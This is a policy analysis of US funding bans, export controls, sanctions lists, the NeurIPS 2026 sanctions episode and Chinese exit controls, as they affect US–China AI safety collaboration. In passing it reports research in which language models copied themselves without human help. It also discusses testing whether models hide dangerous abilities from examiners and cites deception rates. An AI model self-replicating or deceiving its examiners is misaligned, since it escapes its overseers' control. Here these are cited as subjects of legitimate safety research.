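John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed replacing some of those risk assessments with a ban. His SAFE Research Act, set out in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), would bar every federal research agency from funding a university scientist if the scientist or a research collaborator was affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity". The ban would cover the sciences, engineering and mathematics, and would apply to ties from the five years before the application.

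The terms "hostile foreign entity" and "collaborator" are both broad. A hostile foreign entity could be any organisation in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that appears on one of a dozen government lists, or an unlisted one that is subject to its government's influence and supports work on "critical technologies". The unlisted category would cover most large Chinese universities with an AI department. A collaborator includes anyone in those countries the applicant has co-written a paper or done joint research with in the past five years, and any graduate student or postdoctoral researcher the applicant formally advised in that time.

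The bill would have made supervising a Chinese student a risk to the supervisor's later funding. For example, if a professor's doctoral student graduated in 2024 and took a job at Beihang University, that job could have made the professor ineligible for a federal grant in 2027. The bill made an exception for ties that ended within 90 days of its becoming law, but a professor cannot end a former student's employment.

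Applicants would also have had to disclose any travel to the four countries and any conference participation with an organisation there. The University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) counts conference participation among the collaborations that the bill would have penalised. The bill's text does not clearly make it a ground for refusing funding, but agencies could have considered it when distributing grants.

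Another clause of the bill required grant holders, for five years after a grant ended, to get a senior agency official's written approval before sharing unpublished results or expertise related to the grant with a hostile entity or a collaborator affiliated with one. An American who had used federal money to study a dangerous fault in AI systems might have needed that approval before explaining the fault to a counterpart in Shanghai. The bill let agencies waive its funding bans case by case, but this clause made no exception for urgent warnings.

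The House passed the measure in 2025 as part of its version of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with ‘Hostile’ Foreign Ties* (Zhang, 2025) reports that two associations of research universities objected to the measure's "enormously broad definitions" and said the existing disclosure rules were working. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, noted that its ban on teaching relationships contradicted exemptions in a 2022 law. Moolenaar justified the bill by citing his committee's investigations into research ties with China, and said universities should never be "a pipeline for the Chinese Communist Party’s military ambitions".

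The Senate's bill had no equivalent to the SAFE Research Act, and negotiators left the act out of the final draft in December 2025, as McKenzie reports in *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (2025). They also dropped a House clause that would have barred lead scientists on defence projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years, but kept a narrower limit based on a list of named institutions.

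### The Section 1286 list

The Section 1286 list, named after the section of a 2018 defence law that required it, identifies foreign research institutions that the Pentagon says engage in "problematic activities". At first it was mainly a warning, but Congress then attached a funding ban. According to AAU's *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024), the Pentagon may not fund a university's fundamental research (research intended for open publication) if the university conducts it in collaboration with a listed institution. A December 2025 law extended the ban for a year.

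Universities preferred this approach. A letter published by AAVMC (2025), the association of American veterinary colleges, supported the extension because it used a list that institutions already checked. Researchers can look up a name on a list, but they can only guess whether a university "supports" critical technologies. The drawback is that the Pentagon can widen the ban by adding names.

In September 2025, Moolenaar's committee reported that Pentagon-funded researchers had worked with Chinese institutions on about 1,400 papers published over two years. In more than 700 of them, the partners had links to China's defence research and industrial base, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI*. In January 2026, the Pentagon issued new rules that adopted several of the committee's recommendations and extended the ban to organisations on twelve other government lists, including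 the Commerce Department's Entity List.

The Department of War's guidance for reviewers (2026) shows the limits of the ban. The table applies the guidance to a university scientist who has or is seeking Pentagon funding and has contact with a listed institution.

| Contact with a listed institution | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Joint research within the funded project | Not allowed without a waiver from an assistant secretary |
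| Using the institution's equipment in the project | Not allowed |
| Paying the institution or its employees from the grant | Not allowed |
| Holding a post there in the past five years | Allowed, but the Pentagon requires steps to reduce the risk |
| Having a co-author there in the past five years | Allowed with similar steps; reviewers should not reject a proposal on this ground |
| Talking at a conference or in Track 2 meetings, with no joint research | Outside the ban |

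The guidance does not count studying at a listed university as an affiliation. The Pentagon could therefore accept a Chinese scientist as a researcher on one of its grants even if the scientist's degree from such a university would have barred them from entering the United States under Proclamation 10043.

Other official statements are more discouraging. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* warns that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution is "a compliance risk" and may hurt a researcher's eligibility for federal funding, including for projects the Pentagon does not fund. Read together, the two documents imply that an old joint paper should not cause a proposal to be rejected, but a new one might. The University of Illinois tells its researchers to use "extreme caution" before starting or continuing even informal collaborations.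 This advice goes well beyond what the law forbids, but the university has good reason to give it because it depends on federal money.

### The July 2026 update

On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon published a new version of the list, which names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The Pentagon says it has confirmed that these institutions engage in activities that make the misuse of American research more likely. Eighty-eight are Chinese, according to *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily. More than 25 institutions on the list were new.

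Additions to the 1286 list in summer 2025 included quantum research centres and Chongqing University, according to UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025). The 2026 update added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's most prestigious general universities. Both belong to the C9 League of nine elite universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*. Five of the nine are now on the list, while Peking University, Zhejiang University, Nanjing University and Tsinghua as a whole are not.

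China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" and accused Washington of defining national security too broadly. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told China Daily that the list now extended beyond the universities traditionally associated with defence. The list does include general universities, but these can still house military laboratories, and the Pentagon's published list includes no reasons for individual entries.

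Several listed institutions do AI safety research. At Fudan, Xudong Pan and colleagues reported in December 2024 that two openly available language models could make working copies of themselves in tests without human help. American engineers would want to call these researchers if an AI system ever started copying itself across another country's networks. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong built R-Judge, which tests whether language models recognise dangerous behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. A group at Beihang studies how small, deliberate changes to an input can make AI systems fail.

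It is less clear how much of the Chinese Academy of Sciences the list covers. The entry reads "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates" and then names ten institutes and centres, including the Institute of Computing Technology. The Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi has worked on AI ethics and safety, is not among the ten. A university lawyer could conclude that the Institute of Automation is unrestricted or that the ban covers the entire academy. The second reading is safer for the university.

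The list also names one part of Tsinghua, its Center for International Security and Strategy, which is the entry closest to an existing channel for discussing AI dangers. Since 2019, the centre has held Track 2 talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon's ban covers funding for universities, so it does not stop Brookings from meeting the centre. American academics with Pentagon grants can still attend such talks, but they could not use that money to write a joint study with the centre. They may also have to explain the relationship to a cautious research office.

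### Audits and a wider ban

The Pentagon soon pressed universities to act on the list. In August 2026 the Department of War ordered selected universities to audit the foreign collaborations it had identified and end the problematic ones. They had to report by 31 August to stay eligible for future funding. Thirty universities received the order, according to Peck (2026) in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. Physics World reported that they included Harvard, MIT, Cornell and Johns Hopkins, and that the Pentagon had not explained its choice.

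That October, the House Select Committee on the CCP announced that the audits had led universities to end more than 80 collaborations (*Moolenaar*, 2026). This averages about three per university, but one agreement can cover a single shared dataset or an exchange involving dozens of students, so the total doesn't measure how many people lost touch with a colleague. The closures show that universities will cut ties within weeks when their funding depends on it.

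The National Science Foundation's new policy may matter more for AI because the foundation is the main federal funder of academic computer science. In July 2026 it barred researchers from using its money for collaborations with organisations on US restricted-party lists or with their employees. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the foundation had previously decided such cases one by one. AI safety researchers who would not accept Pentagon money often hold a grant from the foundation, and many will now face these restrictions for the first time.

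These rules govern how scientists spend grant money, and friendship and private conversation remain lawful. But scientists' personal contacts are rarely separate from their joint projects, which pay for visits and give busy people a reason to talk every week. Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Changing Terms of US–Sino Research Collaboration*, the introduction to a tracker of these policies, says researchers can no longer treat conference participation and informal networks as routine, though this is the judgement of close observers and not a measurement.

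### Proposals still open in late 2026

Congress and the White House are both considering a government-wide ban. The central clause of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, drafted in June 2026 for the fiscal 2027 defence bill, would stop recipients of federal research awards from using the money to collaborate with any organisation on a restricted list. It restricts how scientists spend a grant but, unlike the main ban in the SAFE Research Act, does not disqualify them for past ties.

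By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a separate one, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense* (2026). The committee's summary lists no such research ban among its Indo-Pacific and emerging-technology measures. In the previous round, negotiators resolved a similar difference between the chambers by dropping the SAFE Research Act.

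The White House budget office can revise federal grant rules without a new law. In May 2026 it proposed a revision that would give political appointees more say over awards. According to China Daily, the proposal cites the Wolf Amendment, the NASA restriction at issue in Anming Hu's trial, as a model for limiting foreign research collaboration across the government. The rule was due to take effect on 1 October, but the Senate passed a stopgap spending measure that would prevent officials from finalising or enforcing it until 11 December.

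## US export controls and sanctions on shared research

Unlike the Pentagon's and the National Science Foundation's rules, which apply only to people who seek their funding, export controls apply to everyone in the United States, including AI companies and researchers who pay for their own work. They cover information as well as goods, so an American scientist can break export law in a conversation. Broad exemptions for open science protect most academic work on AI safety, but they give much less protection to material that safety researchers would rather share with a few trusted colleagues than publish.

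### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly govern civilian technology with possible military uses. Under the bureau's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes any shipment or transmission out of the country, so emailing a file to Shanghai counts as an export. It also includes the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

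"Technology" in this sense is information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. According to Stony Brook University's staff guidance, *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a person can release it by talking or writing about it, or by letting a foreigner inspect something that reveals it. Walking past a closed server cabinet does not reveal any technology to a visitor. Using a password to give someone access to protected technology requires the same permission as handing it over.

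The deemed export rule is based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a scientist from Wuhan who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to naturalised Americans or permanent residents of the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. It therefore does not cover many of the Chinese-born scientists who connect the two countries' research communities. Chinese doctoral students on temporary visas are covered, and their supervisors have to consider what the students can see.

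Whether sharing information covered by the regulations requires a licence depends on what the information is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most ordinary technology falls into a residual category called EAR99, and Americans can send it to most recipients in China without a licence.

### The exemptions for open science

The regulations do not cover published information, which they define broadly as anything the public can get without restriction, including library books, websites and talks at open conferences. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule, also counts a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research or the organisers of an open conference, provided the author intends it to become public if it is accepted. Some encryption software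 remains controlled even after publication.

A second exemption covers fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must not have accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. If they intend to publish their findings, they can discuss them with foreigners before writing the paper. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

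The exemption covers a project's results but not all of its inputs. For example, controlled technology that a company gives a laboratory to work with stays controlled. The exemption also ends when a researcher, university or company decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*.

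Companies that sponsor research often ask to read papers before publication. The research stays exempt if the company only checks that the authors have not accidentally disclosed the company's confidential information, or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. But if the sponsor can suppress an embarrassing finding, the research is not exempt until the sponsor gives up that power.

### One safety project under the rules

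Suppose a professor in California and a colleague at a university in Beijing are developing a test for whether an AI model hides dangerous abilities from its examiners. The Beijing university is not on any restricted list. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) has lent the professor an unreleased model. A visiting Chinese doctoral student is spending a year in the professor's laboratory on a temporary visa.

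**Co-writing the paper.** The professor can exchange drafts, data and analysis code with her colleague without a licence if they intend to publish them. The rule on published information explicitly covers foreign co-authors, so there is little doubt that it applies. She has to keep the developer's confidential material out of the drafts, because intending to publish does not exempt information she has no right to publish.

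A video call about the unpublished test method is also exempt from export controls while the professor and her colleague intend to publish it. But safety researchers sometimes have good reasons to keep a test secret. Developers can train a model to pass a public test, and a method that draws out dangerous behaviour may help someone who wants that behaviour. If the professor decides to withhold the method, she loses the exemption. She probably still needs no licence to discuss it with this colleague, because a general method for testing language models would most likely be EAR99. But that depends on how Commerce classifies the method and on who receives it, and a cautious university lawyer may want both in writing.

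**Sharing unreleased weights or test results.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which GAO, Congress's audit office, describes as requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted models whose weights were already widely available, along with closed models weaker than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

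Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it on the books. The law firm Pillsbury meanwhile warned companies that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so the announcement did not remove all the risk. On 19 November 2026, Commerce formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

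No control entry specific to model weights now restricts the professor, but unreleased weights do not count as published, and how Commerce would classify them is uncertain. The old entry treated them as technology. If Commerce instead treated them as something closer to object code, showing them to a foreign national in California would not be a deemed export, though sending them to Beijing would still be an export. In practice, the developer's contract would probably prevent her from sharing the weights long before export law became relevant.

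Test results are easier to share. A statement that the model deceived its examiners in 12% of trials contains little information about how to build or use a product, so it may not count as technology. But a full transcript in which the model explains how to make a nerve agent could contain controlled information, whatever the purpose of the test.

A visiting student can normally run experiments on a laboratory's restricted computers, because using a computer does not reveal how to make its chips. The professor should check what is stored on them. Giving the student access to a developer's unpublished source code is a deemed export, and the professor needs a licence if that code is on the control list for China. Letting the student run a compiled program without seeing its source does not raise the same problem.

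The student might also want to keep using the computers after returning to Beijing. For years the chip rules did not clearly cover computing power that Chinese users rented over the internet, a gap that Commerce had acknowledged, according to the National Law Review. The November 2026 rule partly closes this gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

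That threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than a student needs to run a safety test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also aims the restriction at overseas data centres. A student in Beijing who logs in to a university cluster in California therefore seems to fall outside it, although any controlled code the student downloads is an ordinary export.

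### The Entity List

These answers change if the professor's colleague moves to an organisation on the Entity List. The Commerce Department can list an organisation when it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organisation threatens American national security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep an organisation on the list even if all the others want to remove it.

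The US Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, to its Entity List on 25 March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses the Academy and a Beijing company of acquiring American items to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The notice gives no evidence for either accusation. Sending the Academy any item covered by the Export Administration Regulations, even one classified as EAR99, now requires a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

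The Academy called the decision unjustified. It said that its research is publicly accessible and that it has taken part in international dialogues on AI safety, according to Cheng (2025) in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*. Neither point rebuts the charge, since an institute can publish openly and also do defence work. But they show that the listing affects an organisation Americans would have reason to talk to about AI safety.

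Two months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had added to the list several companies belonging to Zhipu, one of China's leading language model developers. Huawei has been on the list since May 2019, and the Commerce Department added the computer-vision company SenseTime and the speech-recognition company iFlytek in October 2019. The list also includes universities with close military links, such as Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology.

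A listing still allows some collaboration with an organisation's scientists. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in its guidance that a collaboration limited to fundamental research "cannot be subject to the Entity List's licensing requirements". The table shows how the professor's position would differ if her colleague moved from the unlisted university to the Academy.

| What the professor shares | Colleague at an unlisted university | Colleague at the Beijing Academy |
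|---|---|---|
| Drafts of a paper for open publication | Free | Free |
| A test method they intend to publish | Free | Free |
| A test method they have decided to keep secret | Probably free | Needs a licence, which Commerce would probably refuse |
| Unreleased model weights | Classification uncertain; the developer must also agree | Probably needs a licence, which Commerce would probably refuse |
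| Unpublished test scores | Probably free | Uncertain, because scores may not count as technology |
| A visitor's access to unpublished source code | Needs a licence if the code is on the control list for China | Also uncertain if the visitor works for the Academy, since the release might count as one to the employer |

The difference is greatest for confidential information. The professor can publish details of a dangerous fault for anyone to read, including the Academy, but may need a licence to describe the same fault privately to one of the Academy's engineers. A network for use in crises would have to carry confidential warnings like this. In an emergency she could sometimes avoid the need for a licence by publishing, but that would also tell criminals about the fault.

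Funding rules can restrict research that export law permits. Joint fundamental research with the Academy needs no export licence, but the professor could not use a National Science Foundation grant for it under the July 2026 ban that Quaggin reported, and would need a waiver to use a Pentagon grant. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry objected again to the Pentagon's Section 1286 list and promised "necessary steps" to protect Chinese institutions, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026).

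The Entity List's restrictions could soon cover more companies. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended them to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it suspended the change that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends, an American will have to find out who owns a Chinese start-up before sending it an unpublished result, because the start-up may be restricted even if it isn't listed itself.

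### How Treasury sanctions differ

The Treasury Department keeps a separate list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), who face much harsher restrictions. Their assets under American control are frozen, and Americans generally may not do business with them or provide services to them. The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to an organisation, so a US company can usually buy a service from Huawei if it supplies no controlled item in return. Buying the same service from an SDN would normally be illegal.

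The Treasury uses the SDN list mostly against terrorist groups and criminal organisations, though it also lists some Chinese companies, for reasons such as hacking. It is unclear whether reviewing an SDN's paper counts as a forbidden service. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. This allowed journals to keep reviewing and editing work from Iran and Cuba. That decision concerned researchers in embargoed countries, so it does not settle what a conference may do for an institution that the Treasury has sanctioned by name.

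### The NeurIPS reversal of March 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the leading AI research conference, publicly confused these lists. A San Diego foundation runs it, and thousands of Chinese scientists take part each year. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* cites an analysis by The Economist, which found that about half of the conference's 2025 papers came from researchers with a Chinese academic background. Tsinghua University appeared on 390 of that year's papers, more than any other institution.

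On 23 March 2026, the NeurIPS Foundation said in that year's author handbook that it could not provide services, including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) describes this as the first time NeurIPS had explicitly tied submissions to sanctions compliance. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, says the conference had previously refused papers only from organisations on the SDN list.

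The trouble came from a link in the handbook to what The Transmitter identifies as the Treasury's sanctions search tool. WIRED reported that the database behind it also included the Entity List and a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. NeurIPS would have refused papers from researchers at Huawei and Tencent, who regularly present there. When people objected, the organisers at first defended the rule as a legal requirement.

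Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days. The China Computer Federation appealed to Chinese researchers on 25 March, and other academic groups urged them to stay away from NeurIPS. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which is influential and has government ties, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would spend the money on conferences that respected Chinese researchers' rights. It also said it would not count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when assessing scholars for future funding. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that CAST accused the organisers of politicising academic exchange on the basis of a unilateral American list.

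Researchers outside China also protested. At least six scholars publicly turned down invitations to serve as area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee reviewing. One of them, Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, asked why NeurIPS was the only major machine-learning conference with such a policy. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to a listed institution, refused to review papers.

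On 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook, the organisers withdrew the broad rule. They said on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page that the linked tool covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. They apologised and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. The corrected policy excludes only SDNs, as the organisers say other international conferences do.

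### How far the caution went beyond the law

Export law did not require NeurIPS to reject Huawei's papers. The rule on published information covers manuscripts sent to reviewers and to the organisers of open conferences, so an ordinary submission from a company on the Entity List needs no licence from Commerce. WIRED likewise found that the trade lists carry no rules on academic publishing or conference participation. Only the SDN restrictions gave the organisers a plausible legal reason to refuse anyone, and the 2004 reversal suggests that even those may allow peer review. Since the United States has put hundreds of Chinese companies and universities on its trade blacklists, the mistake could have shut out a large part of Chinese AI research.

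Institutions have reason to err on the side of refusal. Deliberate export violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, while a conference faces no legal penalty for refusing a paper it could have accepted. A university's export office faces the same incentives when a professor asks whether she may host a visitor from Beihang. NeurIPS corrected its error quickly because thousands of authors could read the handbook and threaten to leave. A professor who gets an unnecessary refusal by email has no comparable leverage, and outsiders will rarely hear about the refusal.

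Still, one admitted mistake does not show how common such refusals are. Jiang's question also suggests that American institutions do not routinely behave this way, because the other large conferences had kept to narrower policies under the same laws.

The organisers' retreat and apology did not undo all the damage. At the time, it was unclear whether CAST would restore its travel funding or resume counting the papers, and a young Chinese researcher who depends on CAST's assessments might reasonably have submitted elsewhere. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for the 2025 conference, said in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that individuals and organisations were at the mercy of international politics. The 2026 conference opens on 6 December in Sydney, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris, so Chinese authors can attend without an American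 visa.

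## Chinese controls on researchers' travel and technical exchange

A Chinese researcher with a paper at the Sydney meeting of NeurIPS doesn't need an American visa, but may need permission to leave China. China's rules mostly determine which of its scientists can travel abroad and what they can share there. Beijing has published some of these rules as law. Reporters have learned of others only from unnamed sources, and the government has not confirmed them.

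Exit approval is permission a Chinese citizen must get from an employer or authority before a foreign trip. A professor who travels without it risks trouble at work. An exit ban is a legal order that stops a person from leaving China, and border officers enforce it at passport control.

### Exit approval through an employer

Beijing has for years restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and state company executives, according to *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint. State companies often keep their senior executives' passports. Academics and other public employees have also long been subject to passport holds, as Nusca notes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).

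The steps vary between universities, but an application to travel abroad typically passes through several offices. Suppose a computer scientist at a public university in Nanjing is invited to a workshop in Boston. She gives her department the invitation, her travel dates and the subject of her talk. The department sends the file to the university's international office, and a Communist Party official may also have to approve it. If she has worked on classified projects, the office that protects secrets reviews the trip too. The university then releases the passport it holds for her, and she hands it back when she returns. Any of these offices can delay the trip, and none of them gains much by approving it. She also needs an American visa, so an invitation that arrives a month before the workshop may come too late.

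*In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explains that travelling without an employer's approval, or failing to return a passport, is generally an internal disciplinary matter. Border officers will stop a traveller only if an authority has issued a formal ban, and an employer's approval gives no protection against such a ban. People with access to state secrets face stricter rules. The law itself requires them to get approval before going abroad, and this requirement can continue for a period after they leave the job.

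Promotion can also bring more supervision. Chinese law counts managers of publicly funded universities and research institutes as public officials, and some officials must report when a spouse or child moves abroad. A scientist who becomes a dean or institute director gains access to decision-makers, which makes her more useful in a network of contacts for crises. But she may find it harder to travel and to keep up the friendships she made as a student.

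### What a researcher may send or say abroad

Researchers approved to travel still face legal limits on what they may share. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, grades data by its importance to the state. Organisations need a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, and the law sets stricter rules for "core data", which bears on national security and the foundations of the economy. Ministries and local governments decide what falls into each category.

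Regulators eased the system in 2024 by exempting data produced in academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data. A laboratory in Shanghai can therefore normally send a colleague in California a language model's scores on a public test. Engineers investigating an accident would want records of what users asked a model and how it replied, but those records often contain personal information and so fall outside the exemption.

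The Counter-Espionage Law is less precise. Since July 2023, it has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as state secrets. Researchers can usually recognize a classified document by its marking, but they can't tell from an ordinary file whether an official will later connect it to national security.

These controls can also apply to conversations. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether speaking to foreigners, giving them remote access to a system or carrying a laptop abroad could transfer controlled technology. They recommend written records and "clearly defined information boundaries" before employees travel. An engineer whose company follows this advice would arrive at a workshop knowing which subjects to avoid. These boundaries protect trade secrets, but whoever sets them cannot foresee what the engineer might need to explain in an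 emergency.

The Quincy Institute's *China’s Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation* argues that such laws can complicate joint research, and that officials may become too cautious when their superiors reward avoiding risk. American export offices have a similar incentive, as the NeurIPS episode showed, but Chinese researchers have fewer ways to contest a refusal.

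### From universities to private AI companies

Most of China's leading AI engineers work for large technology companies or start-ups, which the older exit-approval system largely did not cover. Some had to tell the authorities about foreign trips but did not necessarily have to wait for approval, according to Bloomberg's sources.

In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned travel there outright. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* attributes the advice to fears that travellers might leak technical information, that American companies might acquire valuable intellectual property, or that the United States might detain executives to gain leverage over Beijing. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers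 to get permission* adds the fear that staff might be poached. The fear of detention had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request.

Staff at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, also began handing in their passports, but reports differ on when. The Next Web says this happened in March, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention, which suggests March 2025 because DeepSeek released R1 that January. Yet the same article, which followed a Bloomberg report of May 2026, says that the controls at DeepSeek began "earlier this year". InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, dates travel restrictions at Alibaba and DeepSeek to the beginning of 2026. Both dates could be right if DeepSeek collected passports first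 and the government required approval later, but no source confirms that sequence.

The Next Web says the formal reason for taking the passports was that the employees' work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. Some people heard that the measure was company policy, and others that it was government guidance. The difference would matter to an employee who wanted to object, because a company can change its own policy but would be unwise to ignore government guidance.

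Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. They included start-up founders, researchers and executives. Officials chose them by how important they judged each person to be to the country, not just by seniority or employer. Bloomberg could not establish how many people the policy covered or which roles officials might add.

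No official confirmed the report, and neither China's industry ministry nor the two companies responded to Bloomberg's request for comment. Reuters could not immediately verify the account, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). The evidence for a wider collection of passports is weaker. The Next Web attributes that claim to Bloomberg, but the version of Bloomberg's report ThePrint carries mentions passports only at state companies.

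On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the restrictions had spread to the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies, who now needed approval even for short trips. Two people told the agency that officials had already informed several specialists of the requirement. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the report, this was not a general travel ban, and it was unclear whether the requirement covered the relatives of all restricted employees. Officials reportedly planned to add more people over time.

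Bloomberg's reports that engineers and their families need approval to travel rest on anonymous sources, but the Financial Times separately reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving. Together, these reports make it likely that China restricts travel by some AI specialists in the private sector. They do not show how often officials refuse a trip, and most requests may be approved. But if officials select people by their importance to the country, the policy will first affect engineers who understand China's most capable systems. Foreign experts would most want to reach those engineers if one of the systems caused an accident.

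### The border rules of September 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved a 19-article regulation on border controls on 29 June 2026 and published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). The regulation, Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September. It is separate from the approval requirements that Bloomberg described.

The text appears in both languages in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Article 4 gives three grounds for banning a Chinese citizen from leaving:

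| Ground | Who can impose the ban | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the government of the person's home province after checks | Six months to three years after the person returns |
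| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central government department | No limit stated |

The ground that covers technology matters most to AI researchers and is the only one with no stated time limit. It requires a violation, but the article does not require a court to find one first. The words "other rules" and "may endanger" also give officials considerable discretion.

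The authority that imposes an exit ban must normally notify the person in writing of the facts, the legal grounds and how to challenge the decision. It can withhold notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher could learn of a ban only at the airport. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned in the Associated Press's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) that China defines national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without "even these basic procedural protections".

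The government already had a broader power under an exit law in force since 2013, which lets central departments stop a citizen from leaving if they decide the departure "may endanger national security or interests". That clause does not mention a violation. The new regulation mainly makes the link to technology explicit and sets out a common procedure for enforcing bans.

*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese export-control organisation CISTEC, gives Article 4 a broader reading. It concludes that the article provides a clear basis for banning people on national security grounds even if they have broken no specific control law. The text on technology does require a violation, but the 2013 law allows such bans without one. The difference may matter little to a researcher in practice, because officials can choose which power to use.

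Chinese authorities have tried to calm public concern. The National Immigration Administration told the state-run Global Times that the rules would not affect ordinary tourism, family visits, study or business travel. Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) also quotes an unnamed professor at China People's Police University, who said Article 4 did not target academic exchange. The Cyberspace Administration said the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

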